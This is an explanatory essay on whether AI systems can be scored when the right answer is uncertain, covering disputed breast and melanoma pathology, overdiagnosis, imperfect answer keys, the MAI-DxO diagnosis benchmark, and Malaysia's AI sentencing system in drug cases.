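Researchers have measured disagreement most carefully for breast biopsies. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation* describes how three experienced pathologists made an answer key for 240 slides. They read every slide separately, then held meetings and webinars until they reached a consensus diagnosis for each. The diagnoses fell into four categories: benign, atypia (cells that look abnormal but are not cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. Another 87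 pathologists from eight American states then each read 60 of the slides.

Joann Elmore and colleagues published a study of this design in 2015, and the pathologist Andrew Beck, writing in *Progress in Medicine* (2015), called it an important paper of the year. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia. A woman may go home if one pathologist calls her slide benign, but could have surgery if another diagnoses DCIS.

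Pathologists also disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. When they read the same breast biopsies again six months later, they repeated their diagnosis in 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS cases and 53% of atypia cases, according to figures cited in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*. At least some of the disagreement between pathologists must therefore come from the difficulty of applying any boundary to these slides. If they differed only because each used a different but fixed threshold for atypia, they would have given the same answer twice.

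These rates are not typical of a pathologist's everyday work. Of the regions that the three experts marked on the 240 slides, 30% showed atypia. *An NLP-Driven Framework for Automated Radiology–Pathology Concordance Assessment in Breast Biopsy* reports a series of 766 breast biopsies, of which 64% were benign, 24% were invasive cancer and only 6% were of "uncertain malignant potential". Most biopsies are easy, so an AI system could do badly on the uncertain 6% without much effect on its overall score.

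Follow-up does not always settle hard diagnoses. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* reports on ten breast biopsies that a local group of pathologists could not agree on whether to call atypia. Thirteen specialists from Britain and Ireland read them and then met online twice to discuss them. By then, surgeons had removed more tissue from all ten patients and found no cancer, and the next annual mammogram was normal in every case. These results were reassuring for the patients, but they could not show whether the cells in the first sample should be called atypia.

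*Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists in the Setting of a Referral* compares the original diagnoses of 121 moles and melanomas with those of two specialists at a melanoma unit. The diagnoses differed in some way in 68 cases (56%), and the specialists changed five from a benign mole to melanoma. The kappa statistic, which is 0 when readers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, was 0.48 for the diagnosis of melanoma. A referral unit attracts difficult cases, so these figures probably overstate the disagreement in routine work. *Dysplastic Nevi and Superficial Borderline Atypical Melanocytic Lesions* reports that 16 experts who sorted 48 lesions into five classes agreed more closely, with average kappas of 0.70 and 0.72. These kappas are not directly comparable with the 0.48, because they were weighted to give partial credit for near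 misses and the lesions were different.

Disagreement of this kind affects the answer keys used to score AI systems. In *Doctor's Orders*, Schweikhard, Kosanke and colleagues (2024) tested commercial software on chest X-rays from 477 patients at a German hospital. Two radiologists, one with more than five years' experience and the other with more than 20, first checked every X-ray separately for seven conditions, including pneumonia, fractures and tumours. They gave matching answers for 274 patients. They then looked at the other 203 together, agreed on an answer for each, and used the combined results to score the software.

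A 57% rate of agreement is less alarming than it sounds, because a patient counted as a match only if the radiologists agreed about all seven conditions. Two people who agree on each condition a little over 92% of the time, independently, would agree on all seven for about 57% of patients. The source of the abnormal findings is a more serious concern. Of the 226 in the final key, 119 came from the joint reading, so more than half of the abnormalities that the software had to find were in X-rays on which two experienced radiologists had at first disagreed about something.

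Most studies of AI in radiology reuse the reports already in the hospital's files. Schweikhard and colleagues were more careful, but they took no further scans, so the two radiologists had only the X-rays and a short note from the referring doctor. If a tumour was invisible on the X-ray, the radiologists and the software would both have missed it, and the study would have counted the software as correct.

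### The argument that cancer has no gold standard

The dermatologist Adewole Adamson and the physician H. Gilbert Welch turned these difficulties into a general argument about AI and cancer. The argument of Adamson and Welch (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system that detects cancer learns from labelled examples, and developers score it against labels of the same kind.
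2. The labels come from pathologists, who define cancer by how cells and tissue look at one moment.
3. Patients and doctors care about something else, which is whether a tumour would go on to cause symptoms or death if nobody treated it.
4. For small, early tumours, appearance is an unreliable guide to that future, and pathologists often disagree even about the appearance.
5. A system can therefore match the pathologists' labels perfectly and be no better than they are at picking out the dangerous tumours.

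Adamson and Welch expect AI diagnoses to be more consistent than human ones but warn, in a passage quoted by Healthcare IT News, that these diagnoses "won't necessarily be closer to the truth". They also expect harm, because AI makes reading slides faster and cheaper, so laboratories will read more of them. In their Miami Herald opinion article, *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, they add that AI will find subtler abnormalities on mammograms, which will lead to more biopsies and require pathologists to judge fainter irregularities.

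The premises are hard to dispute for early cancer but, as Adamson and Welch accept, they apply much less to large, obvious tumours. Pathologists nearly always agree about invasive breast cancer, and doctors have little doubt that it is dangerous. A system that finds invasive cancers a tired radiologist missed is therefore useful, even if diagnoses of atypia can't be settled.

Developers could avoid the pathologists' boundary altogether by training the system on what happened to patients instead of on what pathologists thought of their slides. Zabihollahy and colleagues describe systems that predict survival or response to treatment from tissue images, and call this perhaps the most challenging use of AI in pathology. But doctors remove nearly every melanoma they diagnose, so the records show how patients fare after surgery, not what the tumour would have done if left alone. Some men with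 low-risk prostate cancer choose monitoring over treatment, and their records are valuable because they show what happens without treatment. However, these are men whose doctors thought it safe to wait, so they are a poor guide to everyone else.

Someone could also object that Adamson and Welch undervalue consistency. If a pathologist's second reading of atypia matches the first only about half the time, a patient's treatment depends partly on the day of the reading. A system that always gives the same answer for the same slide would remove that variation, which is a real gain. But the system may draw the line between diagnoses in the wrong place, and then every hospital that uses it will make the same mistake.

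Adamson and Welch propose having a varied panel of pathologists read each biopsy in the training data. The label would be "cancer" if all of them saw cancer, "not cancer" if none did, and a third category if they disagreed. The system would learn to recognise all three. Patients in the third category could consider less invasive treatment, and Adamson and Welch think these patients should also be more hopeful about their prospects.

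That last claim is plausible, but only follow-up of such patients could confirm it. The size of the third category also depends on the size of the panel. Suppose each pathologist independently has a 90% chance of calling a particular lesion cancer. A panel of three would be unanimous 73% of the time, but a panel of ten only 35%, so the smaller panel would usually label the lesion "cancer" and the larger one "disputed". Even a tumour that every pathologist calls cancer might never have done any harm.

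### Overdiagnosis

Doctors call this last possibility overdiagnosis, which means detecting an abnormality that meets the definition of a disease but would never have caused symptoms or death. It differs from a false positive, in which further investigation can show that the patient doesn't have the disease. An overdiagnosed patient does have it, by the accepted definition, and a second biopsy would confirm the first.

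Researchers can count overdiagnosis by comparing large groups. Suppose they randomly assign 20,000 women to two equal groups, offer screening to one group for ten years, and then follow both for many more years.

| | Screened group | Unscreened group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found during the ten years | 300 | 200 |
| Cancers found afterwards | 100 | 170 |
| Total | 400 | 370 |

After ten years, the screened group has 100 more diagnosed cancers than the unscreened group. Most of that gap exists because screening finds tumours early, and it later shrinks by 70 as similar tumours in the unscreened group begin to cause symptoms. The other 30 never appear in the unscreened group, although the two groups were alike at the start. About 30 women in the screened group therefore received a diagnosis they would never have had without screening. The calculation requires long follow-up, and it fails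 if many women in the unscreened group arrange their own screening. Chance differences between the groups also make the figure of 30 uncertain.

Nobody can say which women were treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Each had a confirmed cancer, and a woman whose life the treatment saved has the same medical record as a woman who never needed it. Their doctors will probably count both as successes. If an untreated patient dies of old age with a small, silent tumour, her doctors can tell that it was harmless to her, but once a tumour has been treated, nobody can find out whether it would have harmed the patient.

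Overdiagnosis also distorts the comparison of AI systems. If biopsy results count as the right answers, a system that flags all 300 cancers found in the screened group scores 100%. A system that somehow left out only the 30 harmless ones would be better for patients but would score 90%. *Lost in digitization*, a review of studies that tested digital pathology, found that none of the 12 it examined reported how much overdiagnosis there was. Studies that compare two ways of reading a slide cannot measure overdiagnosis, because it depends on what would have happened without a diagnosis.

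### Scoring against an imperfect answer key

When a patient either has a disease or doesn't, and the answer key is sometimes wrong, we can calculate how the key's errors affect a score. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 95% of them right, while the answer key is right on 90%. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so the system is no more likely to be wrong where the key is wrong than where it is right.

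| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 855 | 95 |
| AI wrong | 45 | 5 |

The system gets a mark whenever it matches the key. The two match in the 855 cases where both are right and, because there are only two possible answers, in the 5 where both are wrong. The system therefore scores 860 out of 1,000, or 86%. The researcher records an error by the system in each of the 95 cases where the system is right and the key is wrong.

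In general, if the system is right with probability a and the key with probability k, the score is

ak + (1 − a)(1 − k).

A perfect system would score 90% here, because its answers would differ from the key wherever the key is wrong. A system that copied the key, mistakes included, would score 100% but be right in only 90% of cases. The copier would rank first, although it makes twice as many mistakes as the system that scored 86%.

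A system that learned from one group of pathologists will tend to copy their habits, and if the same group also supplies the test labels, it will score higher for doing so. It is also doubtful that the system's errors are independent of the experts' errors when both look at the same image, since a blurred X-ray is hard for both to read.

If a researcher knew that the key was 90% accurate and that its errors were independent of the system's, they could reverse the formula and calculate that a system scoring 86% had a true accuracy of 95%. Without independence, the same score could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 76% to 96%. The accuracy is 96% if the system is right about all 100 cases in 1,000 that the key gets wrong, because those cases account for 100 of its 140 disagreements with the key and only the other 40 are mistakes. It is 76% if the system repeats all 100 of the key's mistakes,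 because all 140 disagreements are then additional mistakes.

When a disease is rare, even a good answer key can make an excellent system look poor. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people have a disease, and that the key correctly identifies 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy. It labels 45 sick people and 95 healthy people as sick, 140 in total. A perfect system would flag only the 50 people who have the disease, including 45 of the key's 140. A researcher who scored the system against the key would conclude that it detects only 32% of cases. *TRIAGE* stresses that the usual measures of a diagnostic test depend on how common the disease is and on the mix of patients. The damage done by errors in the key also depends on both.

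None of this arithmetic applies where the boundary between diagnoses is a convention. Saying that the answer key is right in 90% of cases assumes that each case has a right answer. For a mole in the middle of the range, an AI system can agree or disagree with where a panel drew the boundary, but no further fact settles whether the mole is melanoma. There is a fact about whether the mole would have spread, but the label doesn't record it.

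### Benchmarks made of solved cases

Developers can avoid many of these problems by testing only on cases with a secure diagnosis, and some of the most impressive results come from such tests. In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system works through a case step by step, using a simulated panel of clinical experts to decide what to ask and which tests to order. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it identified the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors working alone on such cases scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without.

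*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the simulation works. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second AI model, the Gatekeeper, has the full published case, including the answer, and reveals a finding only when asked for it. A third model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct and means that any omission would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged.

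The marking seems sound. Doctors at Microsoft independently marked 112 of the diagnoses, half from the system and half from human participants, and their marks differed from the marking model's on five. They thought four of those five had been marked too strictly by the model.

The choice of cases limits the result more. The journal publishes these cases to teach, so somebody must have worked out what was wrong with the patient. A patient who recovered without a diagnosis and never returned would not make a suitable case. The simulation also depends on a known diagnosis. Participants often asked for tests that the real patient had never had, so the Gatekeeper generated made-up but realistic results that fit the rest of the case. This was possible because the diagnosis was in its file, whereas nobody knows what a missing test would have shown in an unsolved case.

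Suppose 100 patients with puzzling symptoms come to a hospital, and doctors eventually confirm a diagnosis for 60 of them. An AI system gets 50 of those 60 right, or about 83%. Its accuracy over all 100 patients could be anywhere from 50%, if it is wrong about the other 40, to 90%, if it is right about all of them. The 83% could therefore be too high or too low for the whole group. Testing the system on more solved cases would not show which, because the unsolved patients may have had rarer diseases, or ordinary ones that cleared up before anyone could test for them.

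Nori and colleagues also point out that none of the 304 patients in the journal's cases was well or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure how often the system finds disease where there is none. False alarms could matter a great deal in a family doctor's surgery. Among 1,000 tired patients, for example, 10 might have a rare and serious disease. If the system recognised 8 of them and wrongly suggested such a disease in 5% of the other 990, it would flag about 58 people, of whom 8, or about one in seven, had the disease.

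The *Science* study also included a set of typical emergency cases, which better reflect daily practice. The system scored 80% on them, and doctors scored 47%. *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes a separate study in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI model the cases of actual emergency patients and graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission. The model matched and often outperformed the doctors. These results suggest that AI does well on more than textbook rarities. But researchers need an established diagnosis to grade against, and some patients never get one.

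Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who evaluate the same patients independently. When the assessments differ and no test or later event can settle which is right, the comparison will show that the system and the doctor disagree, but not whether either is wrong.

A doctor whose patient remains undiagnosed can still use the 83%. The system has often found the answer to hard cases when there was one to find, which is a good reason to take its suggestion seriously and order a safe test that could confirm it. If no test can decide, the doctor should not read the 83% as the chance that the suggestion is right, because nobody has measured how often the system is right about patients like this one. If the suggestion is a borderline melanoma, even a unanimous panel could only tell the doctor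 what to call it, not whether removing it helped the patient.

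## Whether a criminal sentence can be correct

When a borderline mole is removed, there is a fact about whether it would have spread, although no one can find out what it is. There may be no such fact about whether a criminal sentence is correct. *Bread & Kaya 27* (Foong, 2021) describes a Malaysian drug case in which an AI system recommended ten months in prison, the magistrate imposed twelve, and a higher court reduced the sentence to six. All three terms were far below the legal maximum of five years. The defendant, Denis P. Modili, had pleaded guilty, so the courts were not disagreeing about what he had done. It is hard to say what could make one of the three sentences correct and the other two mistakes.

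### The sceptical argument

Judges punish for several reasons at once. Menon (2022), in *Sentencing Discretion*, a speech by the Chief Justice of Singapore, lists four. Retribution, which philosophers usually call desert, requires a punishment in proportion to the harm and to the offender's blame. Deterrence discourages people from committing crimes. Prevention, or incapacitation, stops this offender from committing more of them, usually by locking the person up. Rehabilitation aims to change the offender for the better. A sceptic can argue from these purposes as follows:

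1. A sentence is correct only if it matches a standard that does not depend on what the judge happens to think.
2. That standard would have to come from the purposes of punishment, which often call for different sentences.
3. Legislators and appeal courts rarely fix how much weight each purpose should have.
4. So within the range that the law allows, no sentence is uniquely correct.
5. Nobody can therefore mark an AI recommendation inside that range right or wrong.

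Suppose the right sentence for an offender would be 6 months in prison if only desert mattered, 18 if only deterrence did, 12 if only incapacitation did, and none if only rehabilitation did, because the offender would do best in treatment at home. A judge who gives half the weight to desert and half to deterrence arrives at 12 months. One who gives half to desert and a quarter each to incapacitation and rehabilitation arrives at 6, and one who weights all four equally arrives at 9. Judges don't calculate averages like this, but the example shows how two of them could agree on every fact about an offender and still choose sentences one of which is twice as long as the other.

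Menon's account of Singapore supports the claim that the weight given to each purpose of sentencing is open. The weight varies with the offence and the offender, and the choice of which purpose to put first can change the kind of sentence as well as its length. A young offender may get probation if the judge puts rehabilitation first, while a repeat offender may get preventive detention if the judge puts prevention first. Even with a single purpose, a judge may be unable to rank cases. One broken finger is a less serious injury than two, but Menon doubts that anyone can say the same of a broken dominant thumb and two broken little fingers.

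### Right answers that nobody can prove

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that the law still binds judges when its rules give no clear answer. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) and *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules, with unlimited time and ability, who looks for the principles that best fit and morally justify a community's law as a whole. For Dworkin, the right answer to a hard case is the one that follows from those principles. One of Dworkin's examples was an 1889 New York case in which a man who had murdered his grandfather claimed his inheritance under the will. The statute made no exception for murderers, but the court rejected his claim on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong.

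If Dworkin is right, the purposes of punishment can have correct weights even without a written formula. Hercules, his imaginary ideal judge, could work them out from the statutes, past sentences and the moral principles that best justify both. For instance, Singapore's Parliament removed mandatory minimum sentences for several offences in 2007, and the country's law minister later said that mandatory sentences should be the exception. Hercules could treat this as evidence that the law now gives more weight to an offender's circumstances.

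But the New York court had only two options, and it could use a principle to choose between them. A magistrate with a five-year maximum can choose from sixty prison terms in whole months, as well as fines and other penalties, and it is hard to see how any principle could justify ten months over eleven. Dworkin accepted that two answers could in theory be equally good, but expected such ties to be very rare in a developed legal system. Ties seem much more likely when the options are this close together.

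Dworkin also held that a right answer need not be one that anybody can prove, which matters more for AI advice. Even if Hercules would have given Denis exactly ten months, no actual person could show it, so a researcher would still have no label to score the recommendation against. As with a patient who died after doctors withdrew life support, there would be an answer that nobody knew.

An AI system can read far more cases than a judge, but that would not be enough for it to do the work of Hercules in sentencing. Reading every past case would show what judges had done, but not which justification for it was morally best. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, raise the same kind of objection to a proposal by some judges and scholars to use language models as evidence of what words in legal texts ordinarily mean. They argue that applying a legal term always involves a value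 judgement, and that a judge who consults a model still has discretionary choices to make.

### A range of deserved sentences

The criminologist Norval Morris defended a more modest view in *The Future of Imprisonment* (1974) and later books. He thought that desert sets upper and lower limits on a sentence but does not determine the exact sentence between them. Nearly everyone would agree that ten years is too much for stealing a coat and that a small fine is too little for murder, but nobody can show that a robber deserves 31 months rather than 33. In Morris's view, judges may pursue the other purposes of punishment within those limits.

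Morris therefore agrees with the sceptic that desert does not determine one exact sentence, but he does not agree that every lawful sentence is beyond criticism. The range of sentences a person could deserve is usually narrower than the range the statute allows. If the most that anyone could deserve for possessing a tiny amount of a drug were a year in prison, an AI system that recommended three years would be wrong, even though a judge could lawfully follow it. People will disagree about exactly where the limits lie, but some recommendations would fall outside them on any plausible view.

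Morris also argued for parsimony, meaning that a judge should impose the least severe punishment that achieves the purposes in question. This could bring back a single correct sentence, the shortest one that is enough. In Denis's case, twelve months would be wrong if six would have served just as well. That depends partly on a fact that is hard to establish, because nobody observed what would have happened after six months, and partly on a value judgment about how much crime prevention is enough.

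### When guidelines fix the weights

A legislature or an appeal court can settle some of these questions in advance. In Singapore, the benchmark for a simple assault on a public transport worker is four weeks in prison if the offender pleads guilty and has no criminal record. If an AI system recommended six months for an ordinary case of this kind, a judge could cite the benchmark and call the recommendation a mistake. For drug trafficking, Singapore's courts set starting sentences according to the weight of the drug, and these could be programmed directly into an AI system.

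Guidelines like these usually give an AI developer only a partial answer key. English judges must follow their guidelines unless doing so would be against the interests of justice, and federal guidelines in the United States have not bound judges since 2005. Deciding whether an exception is justified again requires judgement. Menon also explains why Singapore's courts resist formulas. In a charge of possessing counterfeit goods, a pair of earrings could count as two items and a much more valuable object as one. In a casino cheating case, the court rejected a framework built around the amount of money because it could lead judges to neglect everything else that mattered.

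There is also no way to tell from a guideline whether its weights are right. In 2022, Singapore's High Court ruled that a tougher sentencing framework for sexual assault by penetration of a minor applied whether or not the victim had consented. It applied the ruling only to future cases, because earlier offenders in the same position had received far lower sentences. The correct sentence for the same conduct therefore changed only because the courts' convention did, as with the redefinition of sepsis in 2016. An AI system that scores well against a guideline follows it, but the people who wrote the guideline may have chosen its weights badly.

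### Plain errors

Even a sceptic should accept that some criminal sentences are wrong. The Vibes' *Court increases sentence for ATM vandalism after finding Magistrate erred* (2026) reports that a Malaysian magistrate jailed a 67-year-old man for ten months for damaging cash machine screens. The legal minimum was a year, so the High Court could find the mistake without weighing deterrence against rehabilitation, and it raised the sentence to a year.

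Errors of fact can be just as plain. Suppose a court clerk confuses two people with the same name, and the judge sentences a first offender as if they had three previous convictions. Once the mistake is discovered, everyone can agree that the sentence was based on a false belief. If an AI system had used the wrong record, the court could enter the correct one and see whether the recommendation changed.

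Finding an error of this kind still does not reveal the correct sentence. If the system recommends fourteen months with the false record and nine with the true one, the fourteen-month recommendation is no longer justified, but we know only that the nine-month one is free of that error. The original judge might even have chosen nine months for a person with no record. Plain errors show that the sceptic is wrong to treat every recommendation inside the legal range as beyond correction, but more than one possible sentence may remain after all the errors are removed.

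### The verdict and the sentence

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) draws a distinction that helps explain why a court can be wrong about guilt in a way that it may not be wrong about punishment. Rawls called a criminal trial a case of imperfect procedural justice. The result can be judged by an independent standard, that the court should convict only people who committed the offence, but no procedure can guarantee that the court will meet it. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard, so a result is fair if it came from a fair procedure. For example, if people gamble on fair terms and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is.

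The verdict in Denis's case fits the first description. Either Denis possessed the methamphetamine or he did not, and new evidence could in principle have shown that the conviction was a mistake. DNA tests have cleared people years after trials that seemed sound. No laboratory test could show that the length of his sentence was a mistake. On the sceptic's view, a sentence within the legal range is right if the judge reached it properly, much as the gamblers' result is fair if the game was fair.

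Rawls's example concerned only the verdict, and gambling is an imperfect model for a sentence. A judge who rolled a die to choose between six months and twelve would treat every defendant alike, and either sentence would be lawful. Most people would still object, because a sentence has to rest on reasons that concern the offender. A flawless hearing also could not justify a punishment grossly out of proportion to the crime. Sentencing therefore mixes the two kinds of procedure. A court can be wrong about facts such as the weight of the drug or the criminal record, and a sentence is wrong if it is far harsher or more lenient than the offender deserves. Between those extremes, whether a sentence is acceptable depends in large part on how the judge arrived at it, which is also what courts mainly examine on appeal.

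### Reoffending as an answer key

One possible standard for judging a sentence is whether the offender commits another crime. The sentence seems to have worked if the person commits no further crime, and seems to have been too lenient or the wrong kind if the police arrest the person again. Researchers can count arrests and convictions, so an AI developer would have plenty of labels.

However, reoffending is relevant to only one aim of sentencing, which is to stop the offender from committing more crimes. It doesn't show what punishment the offender deserves. Someone who kills a relative for an inheritance may pose no danger to anyone else, and an answer key based on reoffending would then favour immediate release. Such a key also leaves out the sentence's effect on other people, which was the magistrate's main concern in Denis's case. A sentence might deter others without affecting the offender,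 or the reverse.

The sentence also changes the outcome. Suppose that courts send 100 people to prison for six months and another 100 just like them for twelve, and that the police rearrest 2 of each original 100 for every month the group is free. Two years after sentencing, the first group has been free for 18 months and has 36 rearrests, while the second has been free for 12 months and has 24. The longer sentence seems to have reformed people, although both groups had the same rearrest rate after release. Counting from release gives 24 rearrests in the first year for each group, but leaves out any crimes that the extra six months in prison prevented. Prison can also change how people behave afterwards, for instance if they lose their job or get treatment for an addiction.

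Much reoffending is never recorded. Drug possession has no victim to report it, so rearrests for it depend heavily on whom the police search. If the police doubled their patrols in one district, sentences given to its residents would seem to fail more often, even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

Better data would solve only part of the problem. A court might somehow know that out of 100 people like Denis, 30 would reoffend after six months in prison and 28 after twelve. Giving all 100 the longer sentence would then mean 600 extra months of imprisonment to keep 2 people from reoffending, or 25 years for each of those 2. Some judges would think that far too much, while others might accept it for a serious enough crime. They would disagree even with the same data, because they differ on how much a month of someone's liberty is worth.

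### How the Malaysian system works

The Malaysian system bears most directly on these questions because it recommends a sentence instead of scoring the risk of reoffending. Sarawak Information Systems, a company owned by the Sarawak state government, developed it with the judiciary for the courts of Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo. It draws on court records from 2014 to 2019. *Artificial Intelligence in the Malaysian Legal System* (Daud, 2022) explains that the system's main purpose was to make sentences more consistent.

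The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* describes the program's first use, in February 2020, in the case of Christopher Divingson Moinol, an unemployed man of 26. He pleaded guilty to possessing 0.16 grams of methamphetamine. His lawyer asked for a good behaviour bond, and the prosecution asked for prison as a deterrent. The magistrate then opened the program on a large screen and typed in the weight of the drug, any previous conviction, and the defendant's occupation, marital status and age. The program recommended nine months in prison, with an "estimated probability" of 52.56%. The magistrate asked the defendant whether he still wanted to plead guilty, let both sides respond, and imposed nine months.

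According to Foong's summary of the magistrate's judgment in Denis's case, the system produces percentages for a fine and for imprisonment and recommends whichever is higher. The 52.56% was therefore probably the estimated chance that a court would imprison such a person instead of imposing a fine. It was not the chance that nine months was the correct sentence. On this reading, past cases like Moinol's had split almost evenly between prison and a fine, and a small change in the data could have reversed the recommendation.

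Accounts of what goes into the system differ. In Liew's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, the Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak lists employment, age, marital status, nationality, gender and past acquittals. It would be strange if acquittals affected the recommendation, since an acquitted person has not been found guilty of anything. The Chief Judge also says that judges can depart from the advice because the inputs may leave out what is special about a case. The inputs could miss factors like those in an appeal reported by Malay Mail (2026). The High Court judge reduced a man's sentence for sexual offences to a year in prison after considering his existing relationship with the victim, how close the victim was to 16, and the absence of grooming, none of which is on the Chief Judge's list.

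The system bases its recommendation on what earlier judges did, which the law does not treat as decisive. In another Malaysian case that Foong discusses, a judge called past sentences "merely historical statements of what has happened in the past". Relying on past sentences can also hide a disagreement about the purpose of punishment. If half the earlier judges put deterrence first and gave 14 months, and the other half put rehabilitation first and gave 6, a program that averages their sentences will recommend 10 months, which none of them chose. A judge who sees only that number will not see the disagreement behind it. Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, warn that automation can affect how conflicting goals are resolved without necessarily resolving them better.

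From July 2021, courts in Kuala Lumpur and Shah Alam, in peninsular Malaysia, began using the system for 20 common offences. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Malaysia* (2026), a survey of AI in the country's criminal justice system, notes that the system's recommendations there were still based on how courts in Sabah and Sarawak, on Borneo, had sentenced similar people. Using those sentences helps if the aim is one standard for the whole country, but it helps less if local conditions matter, as the magistrate in Denis's case thought they did.

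### When judges followed the advice

Published decisions show judges both accepting and rejecting the system's advice.

| Case | Offence | AI advice | Sentence imposed at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moinol (2020) | Possessing 0.16 g of methamphetamine | 9 months | 9 months |
| Denis (2020) | Possessing 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months |
| Adrian Kheung (2021) | Voluntarily causing hurt | Fine of RM800 to RM1,000 | Fine of RM1,800 |
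| Sukerdi (2025) | Possessing 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months |

In the Adrian Kheung case, the magistrate in Kuala Lumpur fined the defendant 80% more than the top of the recommended range. If the range accurately described past fines in Sabah and Sarawak, the magistrate was harsher than the courts there had usually been. But the fine was not necessarily too high, because those courts could have been too lenient, or the assault could have been worse than the inputs showed.

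Sukerdi bin Damit appealed against his ten-month sentence, partly on the ground that the AI-recommended term was excessive. The High Court in Sandakan upheld the sentence. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that the court found the magistrate had applied the relevant sentencing principles and considered everything that mattered. The court might well have upheld eight months or twelve on the same grounds, so its decision does not imply that ten months was the only correct sentence.

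The only figure for a larger number of cases comes from the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy think-tank. It found that judges in the Sabah and Sarawak pilot followed the recommendation in a third of cases, all of which involved rape or drug possession (reported in Chandran, 2022, *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice*). Some of the other judges reduced the suggested sentence because of mitigating factors, and some increased it because they thought it was too weak a deterrent.

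The one-third figure measures how often the judges and the system agreed. It would measure the system's accuracy only if the judges' sentences were known to be correct, and it could equally measure the judges' accuracy if the recommendations were. Agreement is also harder to reach on a number of months than on a yes-or-no question such as whether to require cash bail. The judges' reasons for departing from the recommendations are more informative. Judges who wanted a stronger deterrent were giving that purpose of sentencing more weight than the recommendation seemed to give it. Those who cited mitigating factors may have had information that the system lacked, or given more weight to something it already took into account.

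The figure also does not show how much the advice influenced judges. A judge who imposed the recommended nine months might have chosen the same sentence without the advice. But Hamid Ismail, the lawyer who defended both Moinol and Denis, worries that young magistrates may accept the AI's view without question. He told Chandran that "the AI acts like a senior judge". The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) describes a study of what Malaysian judges and magistrates think of the system, a subject on which there had been little evidence.

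Malaysia may soon have to decide how to test such systems. The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reports that the government expects to introduce a bill in early 2027 with stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight for high-risk AI. Testers could check whether the sentencing system handles its inputs properly, stays within legal limits and describes past sentences accurately, but they could check whether its recommendations are correct only if someone first decided what the correct sentences were.

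### What could show who was right about Denis

Denis was a 43-year-old father of seven and was already serving eight months for another drug offence, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The system recommended ten months for his 0.01 grams on the same day it recommended nine for Moinol, who had sixteen times as much. Denis's other offence may explain the longer recommendation, but so may his age or some other input. Daud reports a probability of 54.31% for the recommendation. The magistrate added two months, citing the very high rate of drug cases in the area and the need to send a clear message to other offenders.

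Even the size of the disagreement depends on how one measures it. The magistrate ordered the new sentence to run at the same time as the old one. If both had started on the same day, and ignoring early release, a twelve-month sentence would have kept Denis in prison four months longer than the earlier sentence alone, a ten-month sentence two months longer, and a six-month sentence no longer at all. A judge who asks what total punishment Denis deserved could therefore assess the three sentences quite differently from one who asks how much extra punishment this offence deserved.

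The High Court had the authority to replace the magistrate's sentence, but it gave no reasons for the reduction, so its decision does not settle whether the original sentence was mistaken. The court may have found a mistake in the magistrate's reasoning, which would have been a plain error. It may have thought that nobody could deserve more than six months for so little of the drug, which would be a limit of the kind Morris described. Or it may have given less weight to deterrence than the magistrate did, which by itself would not show that the magistrate was mistaken.

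Past sentences could show whether ten months was typical for someone with Denis's recorded characteristics. They could also be used to test the recommendation as a forecast of what a court would do, and on that test it differed by two months from the first sentence and by four from the sentence after the appeal. Neither use would settle whether the typical sentence, or the sentence of an average judge, is a good benchmark. Denis's later conduct would not help much either, because if he had been arrested again after six months in prison, nobody could say what he would have done after ten or twelve.

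Evidence could test part of the magistrate's reason. Researchers could compare otherwise similar places to see whether drug offences fall where courts impose longer sentences for possession. If two extra months deterred nobody else, the magistrate's argument for them would fail. If they did deter a few people, the High Court could accept that finding and still hold that it was unfair to keep Denis in prison longer to deter others.

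## What doctors and judges can learn from experience with AI advice

The magistrate could learn from the appeal in Denis's case that a higher court preferred a shorter sentence, but not why. A magistrate might see hundreds of AI recommendations over a career and get no better feedback on any of them. A doctor who sends a urine sample to the laboratory can compare the AI advice with a culture result a few days later. The doctor therefore has a much better chance of learning from experience when to trust the advice.

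### What feedback has to be like

Doctors and judges can learn this from experience only if feedback meets four conditions. It has to arrive, which it never does for a defendant who stays in jail until trial. It has to arrive while the doctor or judge can still connect it with the case, and before the developer replaces the AI system. It has to be informative, meaning it would probably have been different if the advice had been wrong. A patient's recovery after antibiotics is weak evidence that the prescription was right if most patients like her recover without them. Finally, the decision must not produce the feedback, as it does when doctors withdraw life support and the patient's death seems to confirm their forecast.

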